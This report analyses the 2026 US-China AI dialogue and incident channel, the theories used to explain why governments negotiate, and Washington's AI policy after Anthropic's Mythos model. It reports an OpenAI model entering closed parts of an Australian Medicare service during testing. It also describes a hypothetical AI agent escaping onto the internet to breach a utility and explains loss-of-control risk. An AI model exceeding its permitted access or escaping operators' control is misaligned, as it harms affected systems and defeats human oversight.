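# Why the United States and China Are Discussing AI Rules: Safety Concerns and Domestic Politics

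## What have the United States and China agreed to discuss about AI?

In May 2026, US President Donald Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing that their governments would hold official talks on the risks and benefits of artificial intelligence (AI). In Washington in September, they also agreed to open a line on which either government could warn the other of a serious AI incident. American officials call the talks the Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue, after Trump's preferred name for the technology, while Chinese officials call them the AI Dialogue. Before 2026, the two governments had last formally discussed AI risks in 2024.

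The two countries are also each other's main rivals in AI, and Washington restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to Chinese buyers. Observers disagree about why the rivals would want to discuss its risks. Some point to fear of the technology, others to trade bargaining or domestic politics. Each government published only a few sentences about AI in September, and most of the other public detail comes from one American official, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

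### The risks at issue

A frontier model is one of the most generally capable AI models of its time. An example from the spring of 2026 is Mythos, built by the American company Anthropic. That May, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an old and well-connected foreign policy think tank, cited Mythos as a sign of how fast such models were advancing, according to the newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

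Officials worry about two risks from frontier models, misuse and loss of control. In misuse, the system works as asked but people use it to do harm. For example, a gang could have a model find the flaws in a bank's software and then empty the accounts. In a loss of control, an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot reliably stop or correct. A small incident in June 2026 points toward this second risk. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, disclosed that during an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of its models entered parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service that were closed to the public. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), the company reported no evidence that the model had reached records tied to individual patients. Safety researchers fear a much worse case, in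 which operators notice what is happening and cannot stop it.

Governments that fear misuse will want to discuss who can get hold of powerful models, while those that fear loss of control have more reason to discuss testing before release and human oversight afterwards. American officials have prioritized each of these at different times.

### From Geneva to the Beijing summit

U.S. and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed that humans, not AI, should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. *China-US launch AI dialogue* attributes the nuclear statement to the Geneva talks and reports that direct engagement on AI safety froze for two years after the meeting.

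The nuclear statement is the main precedent for what came later, but it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It leaves open what AI may do elsewhere in a nuclear force, such as in the early-warning systems that would inform that decision. Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, addressed that gap in May 2026. He thought a total ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications was unrealistic, and proposed instead that the two countries work out more detailed procedures for assessing and controlling the risk and bring in other nuclear powers such as Britain, France and Russia.

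Trump visited China from 13 to 15 May 2026. China's foreign ministry announced afterwards that the presidents had held a "constructive exchange" on AI and would establish a dialogue between the two governments, but it did not specify the dialogue's scope. Bessent described coming talks on "AI protocols" that would aim to prevent misuse by keeping powerful models out of the hands of non-state actors. He ranked the talks with trade and investment among the three most important achievements of the visit. Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador in Washington, had used broader language before the summit, saying that the two countries should run a "race to the top" on safety and check the brakes before setting off. His remarks are consistent with a wider agenda than Bessent's, though an ambassador's metaphors are weak evidence of a negotiating position.

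In June, *Making AI new frontier for China-U.S. cooperation* (2026), a commentary in the Communist Party's main newspaper, People's Daily, confirmed the agreement to hold a dialogue. It tied the dialogue to a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", Beijing's phrase for the more settled relationship it wants with Washington. The commentary presents AI as one part of a general improvement in relations.

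Bessent expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks of the May summit, but they began after about eighteen. According to Asia Times (2026), Reuters reported on the planned dialogue on 21 July. On 17 September, a week before Xi was due at the White House, ChinaFile's *What to Watch at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) still described its timing, participants and agenda as unsettled. Chinese officials had never confirmed Bessent's timetable, so the delay does not show that either government was stalling.

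### New York and Washington, September 2026

On Sunday 20 September, Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York to prepare for the summit. Trade took up most of the agenda. Bessent told reporters afterwards that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (ABC News, *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China*, 2026). He argued that the world's two leading AI powers needed to be more transparent with each other. The United States kept export controls on chips out of the proposal, and Beijing had not said by the next day whether it accepted (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026).

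Chinese accounts of the same meeting gave much less detail. A report by the state news agency Xinhua, which ran as China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), had one sentence on AI and did not mention an alert system. Four days later, Commerce Ministry spokesman He Yadong said the delegations had held their "first dialogue on AI" under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The two countries had already held talks on AI in Geneva in 2024, so "first" can only mean the first within that mechanism, a series of trade consultations then in its eighth round.

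He Yadong's remark also shows that the officials who handle AI are the ones who negotiate tariffs. This means that senior people whom the leaders trust are discussing AI, but also that either side could trade progress on AI risk for a concession on something else.

Xi's state visit ran from 23 to 25 September. The agenda included AI, trade and the war in Iran. Trump, who had resisted calls for AI rules at home, did not change his position on them. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) described the summit as producing no major breakthroughs, though analysts saw value in working groups that might keep disputes from escalating. The two governments announced the AI dialogue and the incident channel. Their armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. The memorandum is separate from the AI channel, and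 the Chinese announcement does not connect it with AI, although news reports often mention the two together.

### Two texts, two names

The White House released the American text, a fact sheet titled *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on Friday 25 September. China's cabinet, the State Council, released the Chinese text on Saturday, and the Ministry of Foreign Affairs published it as *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The news report *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two AI passages one after the other. They match almost word for word, so the negotiators probably agreed on a common draft and each government then added its own terms.

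| | The White House | China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
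| Warning line | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |

Writers on AI safety generally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than any human, so readers who know that usage might think the SI Dialogue is a negotiation only about such systems. But the White House simply uses the term in place of "artificial intelligence", a phrase Trump dislikes. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House also said the two sides had agreed to adopt the new term. The Chinese text does not support this claim. Chinese officials wrote "AI" throughout, and Xinhua's reporters were still doing so in November. Either Beijing agreed to something looser than the White House described, or it agreed only to let the Americans use the name they liked.

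The difference between "by November" and "in November" matters little in practice. The word "next" matters more because it implies that both governments counted the New York conversation as an exchange under the dialogue.

The two governments agreed to "exchange views" on AI. Neither accepted a limit on developing or deploying AI, a common testing standard or any form of inspection, and neither said that later rounds would aim for these. People who say the two countries are negotiating AI rules are describing what they hope or fear the dialogue may lead to. The Chinese ministry listed AI seventh among eight outcomes, between cooperation against narcotics and the lease of two giant pandas to Atlanta's zoo. The order should not be read as a ranking, but several nearby items are at least as long and detailed as the one on AI.

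### The incident channel

The incident channel is the more concrete of the two arrangements. For example, a Chinese company might be testing an AI agent, a model that can carry out long tasks on a computer by itself, when the agent gets onto the open internet and breaks into the network of an American power utility. The utility's engineers would see an intrusion from China. American officials would have good reason to suspect the Chinese state, and might respond as if to an attack. A prompt message from Beijing, with some technical detail, would give them another explanation to check before they acted, though it would not prove that the intrusion was an accident.

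Chinese scholars had raised this danger before Bessent made his proposal. Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua center, warned in May that one country might misread a malfunctioning AI system as a deliberate attack by the other. She thought a broad framework for cooperation was unrealistic and recommended narrow measures, including a way to communicate about AI incidents. Xiao does not speak for the government, but the idea was circulating in Beijing four months before the New York meeting, so the channel was not a purely American idea.

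The wording became weaker between New York and Washington. Bessent had proposed a "notification mechanism", which suggests that a government would be expected to report certain events. The two September texts instead use the term "communication channel", which would allow such reports, but neither text requires a government to use the channel.

The scope has also changed. In September Bessent spoke of incidents that could affect national security. The official texts cover SI or AI incidents without qualification. In November Bessent described a way for each government to quickly notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models. That version would exclude, for example, a criminal attack using a third country's model, even if both governments had an interest in hearing about it.

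EconoTimes pointed out in mid-November that no public document specifies which incidents qualify, who would staff the line, or what a government should do after receiving an alert. Berkowitz had raised the question of thresholds the day after the summit. The Medicare case shows why a threshold is hard to set. The model was American, the computers were Australian, and OpenAI found no sign that the model had exposed patients' records. Washington would have had nothing to tell Beijing if the test is harm to the other country's security. The incident would count if the test is whether a model went somewhere its developer had not intended, but the two governments might then use the channel often. The developer will usually learn of such an incident first, so a government can warn its counterpart quickly only if the developer has already reported it.

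Commentators have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, drew on the same history, according to EconoTimes, but argued that the United States and China still lack shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond, so one side could still mistake a technical failure for an attack. The comparison is also imperfect because radar and satellites can detect a missile launch and show where it came from, while an intrusion by an AI agent may go unnoticed for weeks and be hard to trace. A government that used the channel would therefore often be admitting to something its rival did not know. It would also reveal how capable its companies' models were and how poorly they had been contained. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, suggested that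 cooperation might start with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, but warned that distrust could hold up even that.

### November: an agenda and a claim about military decisions

Bessent gave the fullest public description of the dialogue on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. He wanted the dialogue to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a news report based on his prepared remarks. He also expected the two sides to compare best practices for testing advanced models before release and keeping human judgment in command of the technology.

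This is a different emphasis from May, when Bessent spoke of keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. Testing models before release can also help prevent misuse, but keeping humans in command of the technology addresses loss of control. The change may reflect broader American concerns. It may equally reflect what Chinese negotiators were willing to discuss, or the audience at a gala dinner for supporters of US-China relations. Bessent said that he expected these exchanges, but he did not say that China had agreed to them, and the Chinese summary of the September summit does not mention any such work. *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026), a Xinhua report, includes his remarks about shared risks and misunderstandings but does not mention testing or the alert channel.

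Trump and Xi met for the third time that year on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The meeting lasted about an hour, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). The next day Bessent told the American business channel CNBC that the presidents had reached an understanding about AI in war, and counted it among the major achievements of Trump's trip.

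*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) quotes Bessent describing the agreement in three different ways. He first said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", then that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should be launched without a human being involved. A rule about any military decision would cover a drone choosing its target or a ship's defences firing at an incoming missile, while a rule about launching major operations would let AI do both on its own. "Involved" is also vague. It includes an officer who must approve a strike, and perhaps one who only watches a screen and could intervene.

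On any of these readings, the Shenzhen understanding goes beyond the 2024 nuclear statement because it includes conventional forces, but it is less well supported. In 2024 the two presidents affirmed a principle together. The evidence for the Shenzhen understanding is Bessent's recollection in a television interview, and he had reason to present the trip as a success. Xi's opening remarks, as Ng quotes them, were about the relationship in general, covering the right way for two major countries to get along and the need to manage differences. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reports that Xi said at the time of the September summit that AI must develop under human control. The understanding is consistent with that view, which makes Bessent's account believable but does not establish which of his three versions, if any, China regards as a commitment.

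It is also unclear whether the exchange due in November took place. By 17 November, the day before the APEC summit opened, the governments had not announced a separate date for it, and by early December there appeared to be no public report of a separate session. The officials may have met without publicity, or they may have treated the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as the exchange. Bessent had said in his New York speech that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. If they did neither, the two governments missed the only deadline they had set themselves on AI.

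Trump and Xi plan to meet a fourth time in mid-December, at the summit of the Group of 20 large economies in Miami. AsiaOne reports that they left tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce, which runs until 10 January 2027, to be discussed there after their Shenzhen meeting. It does not mention the dialogue or the incident channel.

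## How can outsiders tell why a government enters such talks?

Neither government has explained in detail why it agreed to the dialogue. A fuller explanation would not settle the question, because officials choose their public reasons to suit their audience. A treasury secretary who wants a deal with Beijing will stress common threats, while a president addressing his supporters will promise that no foreigner will restrict American companies. Both may mean what they say and still leave out the reason that mattered most.

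Governments also have several motives at once, and even insiders disagree about the mixture. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) reports two officials' explanations of Japan's 1978 promise to its allies of faster economic growth. One in the finance ministry attributed the decision to "seventy percent foreign pressure, 30 percent internal politics", while one in the trade ministry guessed "fifty-fifty". The paper also cites a study of international crises that found top decision-makers divided in half of the cases.

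### Two-level games

Putnam described many international negotiations as a two-level game, in which a leader needs an agreement that is acceptable both to foreign counterparts and to party figures, government agencies, interest groups and political advisers at home. Putnam calls the set of agreements that a country's domestic groups would accept its "win-set", and a deal is possible only where the two countries' win-sets overlap. The model also applies to one-party states, where an army or a ministry may be able to block an agreement in practice even without a vote, though an entrenched dictatorship can less credibly claim that opinion at home forbids a concession.

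Putnam's main example is the Bonn economic summit of 1978, which also produced the Japanese promise. The West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, agreed there to extra government stimulus worth 1 percent of national output. He acted reluctant in public to the end, but he "let himself be pushed" into a policy that he privately favoured and could hardly have got past his finance ministry, his coalition partner and the central bank without a summit deal. American negotiators occasionally invited foreign officials to press Washington harder about its oil imports. Anyone who relied on Schmidt's public statements would have thought he opposed the stimulus. Putnam found that even the negotiators at Bonn were usually wrong about politics in one another's countries.

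In Putnam's account, a chief negotiator may want to improve his standing at home, tip a domestic argument towards a policy he already prefers, or serve the national interest as he sees it. The AI talks could serve all three purposes. A president might hope they will please voters. An official who wants stricter testing of AI models but cannot get it at home might cite a promise to Beijing as an argument for it. Either might also believe that an unexplained AI accident could start a war.

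Putnam acknowledged that leaders can say somewhat different things at the domestic and international tables, but "in the end either energy prices rise or they don't". Outsiders therefore learn more from what governments do than from what they say, especially when the action requires them to give something up.

### Costly signals

James Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways leaders can make a statement about their interests credible. They can tie their hands by doing something that will expose them to political consequences at home if they do not follow through, such as publicly promising to defend an ally. Or they can sink costs by taking an expensive step at the outset, such as mobilizing troops.

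Fearon was writing about how states communicate their interests to each other. Lisa Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, applied his distinction to institutions, which may work as commitments or as costly signals. In AI talks, a government would tie its hands by announcing that it will report every escape of a model within a day, because critics could hold it to the promise. It would sink costs by holding back an American or Chinese model for two months so that the other side's experts could examine the test results. An agreement to "exchange views" does very little of either, because signing it requires little sacrifice and few actions would violate it.

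A government's sacrifice, however large, is evidence of a particular motive only if a government without that motive would be unlikely to make it. A government that wanted only good publicity from a summit would be unlikely to hold back a model, but a government might do so either because it feared the model or because it wanted to assert its authority over the company.

Signals can also mislead. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev 2005) points out that mobilizing troops both costs money and improves the chance of winning a war. Bluffing is possible in models that include both effects, but not in models where a signal has only one of them. *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager 2024) discusses how conversations that carry no direct cost, including private ones between adversaries, may change what states believe about each other's intentions. Bessent and He Lifeng may have learned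 a good deal from each other in New York, but outsiders can't use what they learned as evidence.

### One week in September 2026

Public and private positions can differ widely, as they did in the week of the Washington summit. On Sunday 20 September, after proposing the incident channel, Bessent told reporters that he wanted "a shared vision of common goals and common threats". According to ABC News, he and Greer also said the two sides had agreed to put a new Board of Trade into operation.

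Two days later, Secretary-General António Guterres opened a session of the United Nations by calling for more oversight of AI. Less than an hour afterwards, Trump told the session that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control the technology. *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026) reports that Trump likened people who warn about AI to those who had warned about global warming.

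On Thursday morning, hours before his talks with Xi, Trump wrote on his social network that AI would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is". He added that China held the same position and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). Standing beside him at the White House, Xi later said that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) took this as a sign that Xi was somewhat open to setting boundaries.

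The two presidents talked for about 90 minutes. China's foreign ministry reported that Trump had said AI "concerns the future of humanity" and that the two countries should strengthen cooperation on it. *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026) noted that the White House had published no account of its own by Friday morning. The fullest early record of Trump's private words therefore came from Beijing, which had an interest in showing him as agreeable. The White House fact sheet followed that night. The next day Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, issued an urgent bulletin on the dialogue and the channel, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

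*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes early signs that the administration's public posture and private diplomacy "don't fully line up". There are at least three possible explanations for the gap.

The administration may have been divided, with Bessent in favour of some kind of rules and Trump against them. Putnam advised scholars to treat "the state" as a plural noun because of such divisions. But Bessent said on 10 November that Trump had directed the dialogue, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). His statement is modest evidence, because officials gain authority by claiming the president's backing. The White House fact sheet also suggests that Trump accepted the talks, since it gave the dialogue his own name for the technology and he could have kept the talks out of the fact sheet if he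 objected to them.

Trump may instead have been speaking to voters. His UN speech came six weeks before the midterm elections of 3 November, a date he mentioned when he predicted a peace deal with Iran, according to The Straits Times' *Trump at UN* (2026). Putnam observed that leaders sometimes benefit at home by loudly rejecting an international deal, and that summits bring them publicity even when they achieve little. But this explanation is hard to test, because if both the rejection on Tuesday and the agreement on Friday count as bids for votes, then almost anything Trump could have done that week probably would too.

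There may also have been no real contradiction, because Trump may have wanted talks too narrow to lead to regulation. He had rejected global control of AI and new guardrails at home, and a warning line would impose neither. It could also help him resist larger demands. On the Wednesday, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the UN Security Council to start with small universal agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then develop ways to verify each government's commitments, and then create a global alert system. Trump and Xi agreed only to something like the alert system, and only between their two countries.

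This last explanation fits Trump's public words best, but the narrow result doesn't show what the aim was, because officials who wanted strict rules would probably have had to start small too. In July the consultant Paul Triolo expected a first meeting to settle basic terms at most, such as what counts as a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America also expected limited results but considered a channel for sharing observations an important starting point, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint.

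Xi's words deserve the same suspicion. Roytburg noticed that Xi's line about human control closely matched what speakers had told the Security Council the day before. The line let Beijing look like the responsible party, without Xi giving anything up, in a week when looser American chip controls were among his main requests.

### What to look for

Because one week of statements fits so many explanations, it helps to predict what each motive would lead a government to do. The table lists these predictions for five possible motives.

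| If the main motive is | Timing | Agenda | Who leads | What the government gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety fear | Soon after an alarming model or incident, whatever the political calendar | Testing, alert thresholds, human oversight | Security officials and people who can evaluate models | Secrecy about its own failures, and some speed |
| Voter pressure | Before elections, or after opinion shifts | Visible promises on matters that voters complain about | The leader and political advisers | Little to the foreign government; perhaps the goodwill of AI companies |
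| Restraint of companies | After a clash with a developer, or before a major release | Duties on developers, such as reporting incidents | Regulators and industry officials | Some of its own companies' growth and lead |
| Political control | When AI threatens the Party's hold on information or companies | Each state's right to govern AI at home | Party, internet and internal security bodies | Some innovation at home, but no authority to outsiders |
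| Bargaining advantage | Around summits and trade deadlines | AI tied to chips, tariffs or market access | Trade and finance officials | Concessions on AI only in return for something else |

These expectations assume a government with one dominant motive, but real governments often have mixed motives. The timing of the talks fits two rows. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that in May, American officials attributed the sudden interest in an emergency channel to shared alarm over Anthropic's model Mythos. That suggests fear was a motive. But those discussions took place just before Trump's state visit to China, when both governments were looking for things to agree on.

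The choice of lead official is also ambiguous. Bessent's role suggests bargaining, but Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the September talks, offers a more ordinary explanation, that he has a long-standing interest in AI and was already in charge of the trade negotiations from which the dialogue grew. Experts also disagree about what kind of team Washington sent to Geneva in 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes American technical experts facing Chinese political and foreign policy officials. Asia Society describes the American team as generalist diplomats and White House staff who lacked the technical capacity to deal with frontier models. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* infers from the same delegations that Beijing treated the talks mainly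 as a way to steady the relationship, while Washington treated them as a matter of national security and technology.

The column showing what a government gives up is the most useful, because giving something up comes closest to an action that an insincere government would avoid. This column also has the fewest entries so far.

### Thin results and weak agencies

A government that fears AI might still have produced only a promise to talk by now, even though one might expect more from it. Asia Society offers a possible reason. Both countries have what it calls an "expertise-authority gap", meaning that the people who know how to test frontier models are not the people with the power to act on the results.

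The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has most of the US government's expertise in testing AI models. CAISI cannot license a model or stop its release, and companies submit their models voluntarily. The National Security Agency has far more influence, but its role as an intelligence agency makes it an awkward participant in early talks with China. The Treasury leads the talks with a small staff and little experience in AI.

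China has a similar difficulty. Its internet regulator oversees online content and registers AI services, while the industry ministry handles technical standards. The foreign ministry speaks for China abroad but cannot direct either of them or the army. China's closest counterpart to CAISI is a network of research institutes. Some of its members test models, but the network itself does not.

If Trump and Xi agreed that each country would test whether its most capable models could help with biological weapons before releasing them, American officials would need companies' consent. Chinese officials would first have to decide which body does the testing, then persuade several more powerful bodies to respect its findings. Asia Society concludes that without capable agencies, a leader's endorsement yields "a channel rather than a process", though it still regards mistrust and strategic competition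 as fundamental.

Putnam used the term "involuntary defection" for cases in which a negotiator makes a promise in good faith but cannot keep it because someone in the domestic negotiations refuses to go along. Negotiators who foresee this will promise less. After the Bonn summit, President Jimmy Carter stressed that each leader had been careful "not to promise more than he can deliver". The vague texts of September 2026 could reflect the same caution.

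But weak capacity can also be an excuse. Putnam warned that a negotiator may pass off unwillingness as inability, and governments choose how strong their agencies are. In April 2026 the White House pushed out CAISI's new head four days into the job because he had worked at Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told the centre to pause publishing its model evaluations. A government that badly wanted expert testing would be unlikely to do either.

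The argument also excuses some delays more than others. Both governments are short of the technical knowledge needed to agree on which incidents are serious enough to report, but they don't need it to decide which office answers the line. EconoTimes found that neither government had publicly made that decision as of mid-November. Asia Society expected any fuller arrangement to take at least one to two years, so the budgets and staff that each government assigns to the work in 2027 will be better evidence of its intentions than the wording of the September announcements.

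## Did fear of dangerous AI change policy in Washington?

When Trump returned to office in January 2025, he dropped most of the AI safety policy he inherited. President Biden's 2023 executive order had listed "safe and secure" AI first among its eight principles and called for standardized evaluations of AI systems, according to the text on GovInfo, a federal document archive. It also required companies training the largest models to share some of their safety test results with the government. Trump revoked the order on his first day. Three days later he signed a new one that made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", according to the text published by CounselStack.

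Vice President JD Vance took the same message abroad on 11 February 2025, when he told an international AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which Chiang has republished, cites the speech and calls the AI race "America's to win". Officials also turned Biden's AI Safety Institute into CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. Goldman (2026) noted in *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* that the new name dropped the word "safety".

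The Trump administration initially showed little interest in discussing AI risks with China. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, urged Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue that had begun in Geneva, but found them "far more laissez-faire". In May 2026 he told the Los Angeles Times, in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, that this had "all changed in the past few weeks". Sullivan was watching the administration from outside, and he would naturally welcome a revival of the talks he had worked on. But he had no obvious reason to flatter a Republican White House, and the timing he described fits what officials were doing that spring.

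### Mythos and the banks

In April 2026 Anthropic announced its Mythos model but held it back from general release. The company said that Mythos could, at a user's direction, find and exploit "zero-day" flaws in every major operating system and web browser. These are flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about, so no fix exists when an attacker first uses them. Mythos could also combine flaws that would do little harm alone. For example, one flaw might let an attacker run a program inside a victim's browser, a second might let that program reach the rest of the computer, and a third might give it an administrator's powers.

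Anthropic gave access to its model only to a set of trusted partners, under what it called Project Glasswing. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, adds that OpenAI soon previewed a model with similar abilities to selected companies and agencies. Officials therefore had reason to treat the danger as extending beyond one company's product.

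Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called leading financial executives to an urgent meeting about how Mythos could affect their industry. According to the Los Angeles Times, Bessent left the meeting "spooked" by the banks' weaknesses and told colleagues that the government should review future models. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reported on 14 May that the Treasury had also begun working with the 11 largest banks to repair flaws in their software, and planned to do the same with regional and community banks.

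Bessent was also pressing his colleagues in private. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) cites several officials who said he thought the government was responding to Mythos too slowly, especially in protecting banks and critical infrastructure such as power and water systems. These private warnings are better evidence of fear than a speech would be, because Bessent was arguing against the direction of his own administration's policy and had no audience to please. However, the officials were anonymous, and some may have wanted to present him as the only person acting with urgency.

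The administration was also in a legal dispute with Anthropic at the time, so it had no reason to take the company's warnings on trust. Federal agencies rushed to get access to Mythos, and they had a motive besides fear. A tool that finds unknown software flaws is dangerous in criminal hands, but an intelligence service can also use it against an adversary.

### The order that Trump cancelled

For a few days in early May, it looked as though the White House might require licences for AI models. On 5 May CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. The next day Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said on television that officials were studying an executive order that would allow the release of future models only after they had been "proven safe — just like an FDA drug". The Food and Drug Administration (FDA)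 can keep a medicine off the market until its maker has shown that it is safe and effective. A similar power over AI would have gone well beyond Biden's order, which required companies to report test results but not to get permission before releasing a model.

The administration soon dropped the idea. Görgen (2026) reports in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* that CAISI removed the details of its new agreements from its website within days. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, reportedly played down Hassett's comments. The White House also sent its allies in the technology industry a memo promising that any federal review of new models would be strictly voluntary.

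Görgen describes two factions. Wiles, Bessent and national cyber director Sean Cairncross saw Mythos as a national security emergency. David Sacks and his allies in venture capital saw frontier models as a competitive asset that needed protection from government regulators. Sacks had left his post as White House "AI and crypto czar" in March, but he still co-chaired the president's council of science and technology advisers.

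The factions agreed about the threat more than they appeared to. Sacks told Fox Business that Chinese and other models would have advanced hacking abilities within six months. He concluded that the country should harden its computer systems instead of constraining its AI companies, because constraints would not affect models built elsewhere. The side that wanted an order was itself divided. Bessent and Cairncross disagreed over who was responsible for what, and Bessent considered Cairncross too slow.

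By 21 May the two sides had a compromise text, and the White House had invited the heads of the leading AI companies to watch Trump sign it that afternoon. He called off the ceremony about an hour before it was due to start. The Washington Post, cited by Görgen, reported that Sacks, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk, the owner of xAI, had each spoken to him since the previous night. Trump told reporters that the order "could have been a blocker" and that he did not want to endanger America's lead over China.

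The leaked draft hardly fits that description. Companies could choose whether to take part, and a clause stated that the order should not be read as authorizing a licensing system. Sacks had told a senior official that he still worried the voluntary reviews might become mandatory. That objection is more understandable, since a government that has set up a system for testing models can later require companies to use it.

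Trump signed a revised order on 2 June, a day after discussing it with Sacks and White House staff. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* credits Sacks with winning a shorter testing period, a voluntary framework and a scope limited to advanced models. It also reports that Sacks and Ryan Baasch, Hassett's deputy, pushed for the ban on licensing. But the May draft already included the voluntary framework and the ban, so Sacks had either won those points earlier or received credit for more than he changed in the final days. CSIS found the two versions largely similar except in how long the government would have early access.

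| | Leaked draft, May 2026 | Signed order, 2 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Participation by developers | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Government's early access | 90 days before launch | Up to 30 days before release to "other trusted partners" |
| Mandatory licensing | Expressly ruled out | Expressly ruled out |
| Role of the National Security Agency (NSA) | Runs classified evaluations of models | Its director decides which models the framework covers |

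### What the June order does

The signed text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a classified test of how well AI models can attack computer systems. The NSA's director uses the results to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model".

Suppose Anthropic has built a successor to Mythos and wants to give it first to some banks and software companies. Under the framework, it could ask the government whether the model is covered. If so, Anthropic could give federal testers access for up to 30 days before the first outside partners receive it, which may be long before the public does. It could also work with officials to choose which companies get early access. Each of these steps is voluntary, and the order gives the government no power to delay the release if the testers find something alarming.

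The order's firmest requirements apply to the government itself. Agencies had 30 days to start strengthening the defences of military and civilian networks. The Treasury had the same deadline to set up a clearinghouse, which coordinates the search for software flaws with AI companies and infrastructure operators and helps distribute repairs. The order also directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

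All of this concerns misuse, and nearly all of it concerns hacking. The government's test would measure whether a model can hack into a bank, but not whether it might do so unasked or whether its operators could stop it. The results could still help in judging the danger from a loss of control, since a model that is poor at hacking would do less damage if it escaped, but that would be a side benefit. The accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes the aims as stronger cybersecurity, protection for critical infrastructure and continued American leadership in AI.

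Outsiders can't easily tell how much of the framework works. The government had not published the criteria for its reviews by early September, according to the Reuters report *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026). The agencies may have missed their deadline, or finished the work and kept it secret, as the order allows.

### Which danger Bessent had in mind

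Bessent's explanation of the China talks in May matched the domestic policy he had been pushing. The protocol he described to CNBC (*U.S. can hold AI talks with China*, 2026) was meant to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors". Lawder reports that officials at the time feared criminals or terrorists would use Mythos to disrupt markets and the financial system. In the same CNBC interview, Bessent said that he did not want to stifle innovation and that everything American companies had done so far was voluntary.

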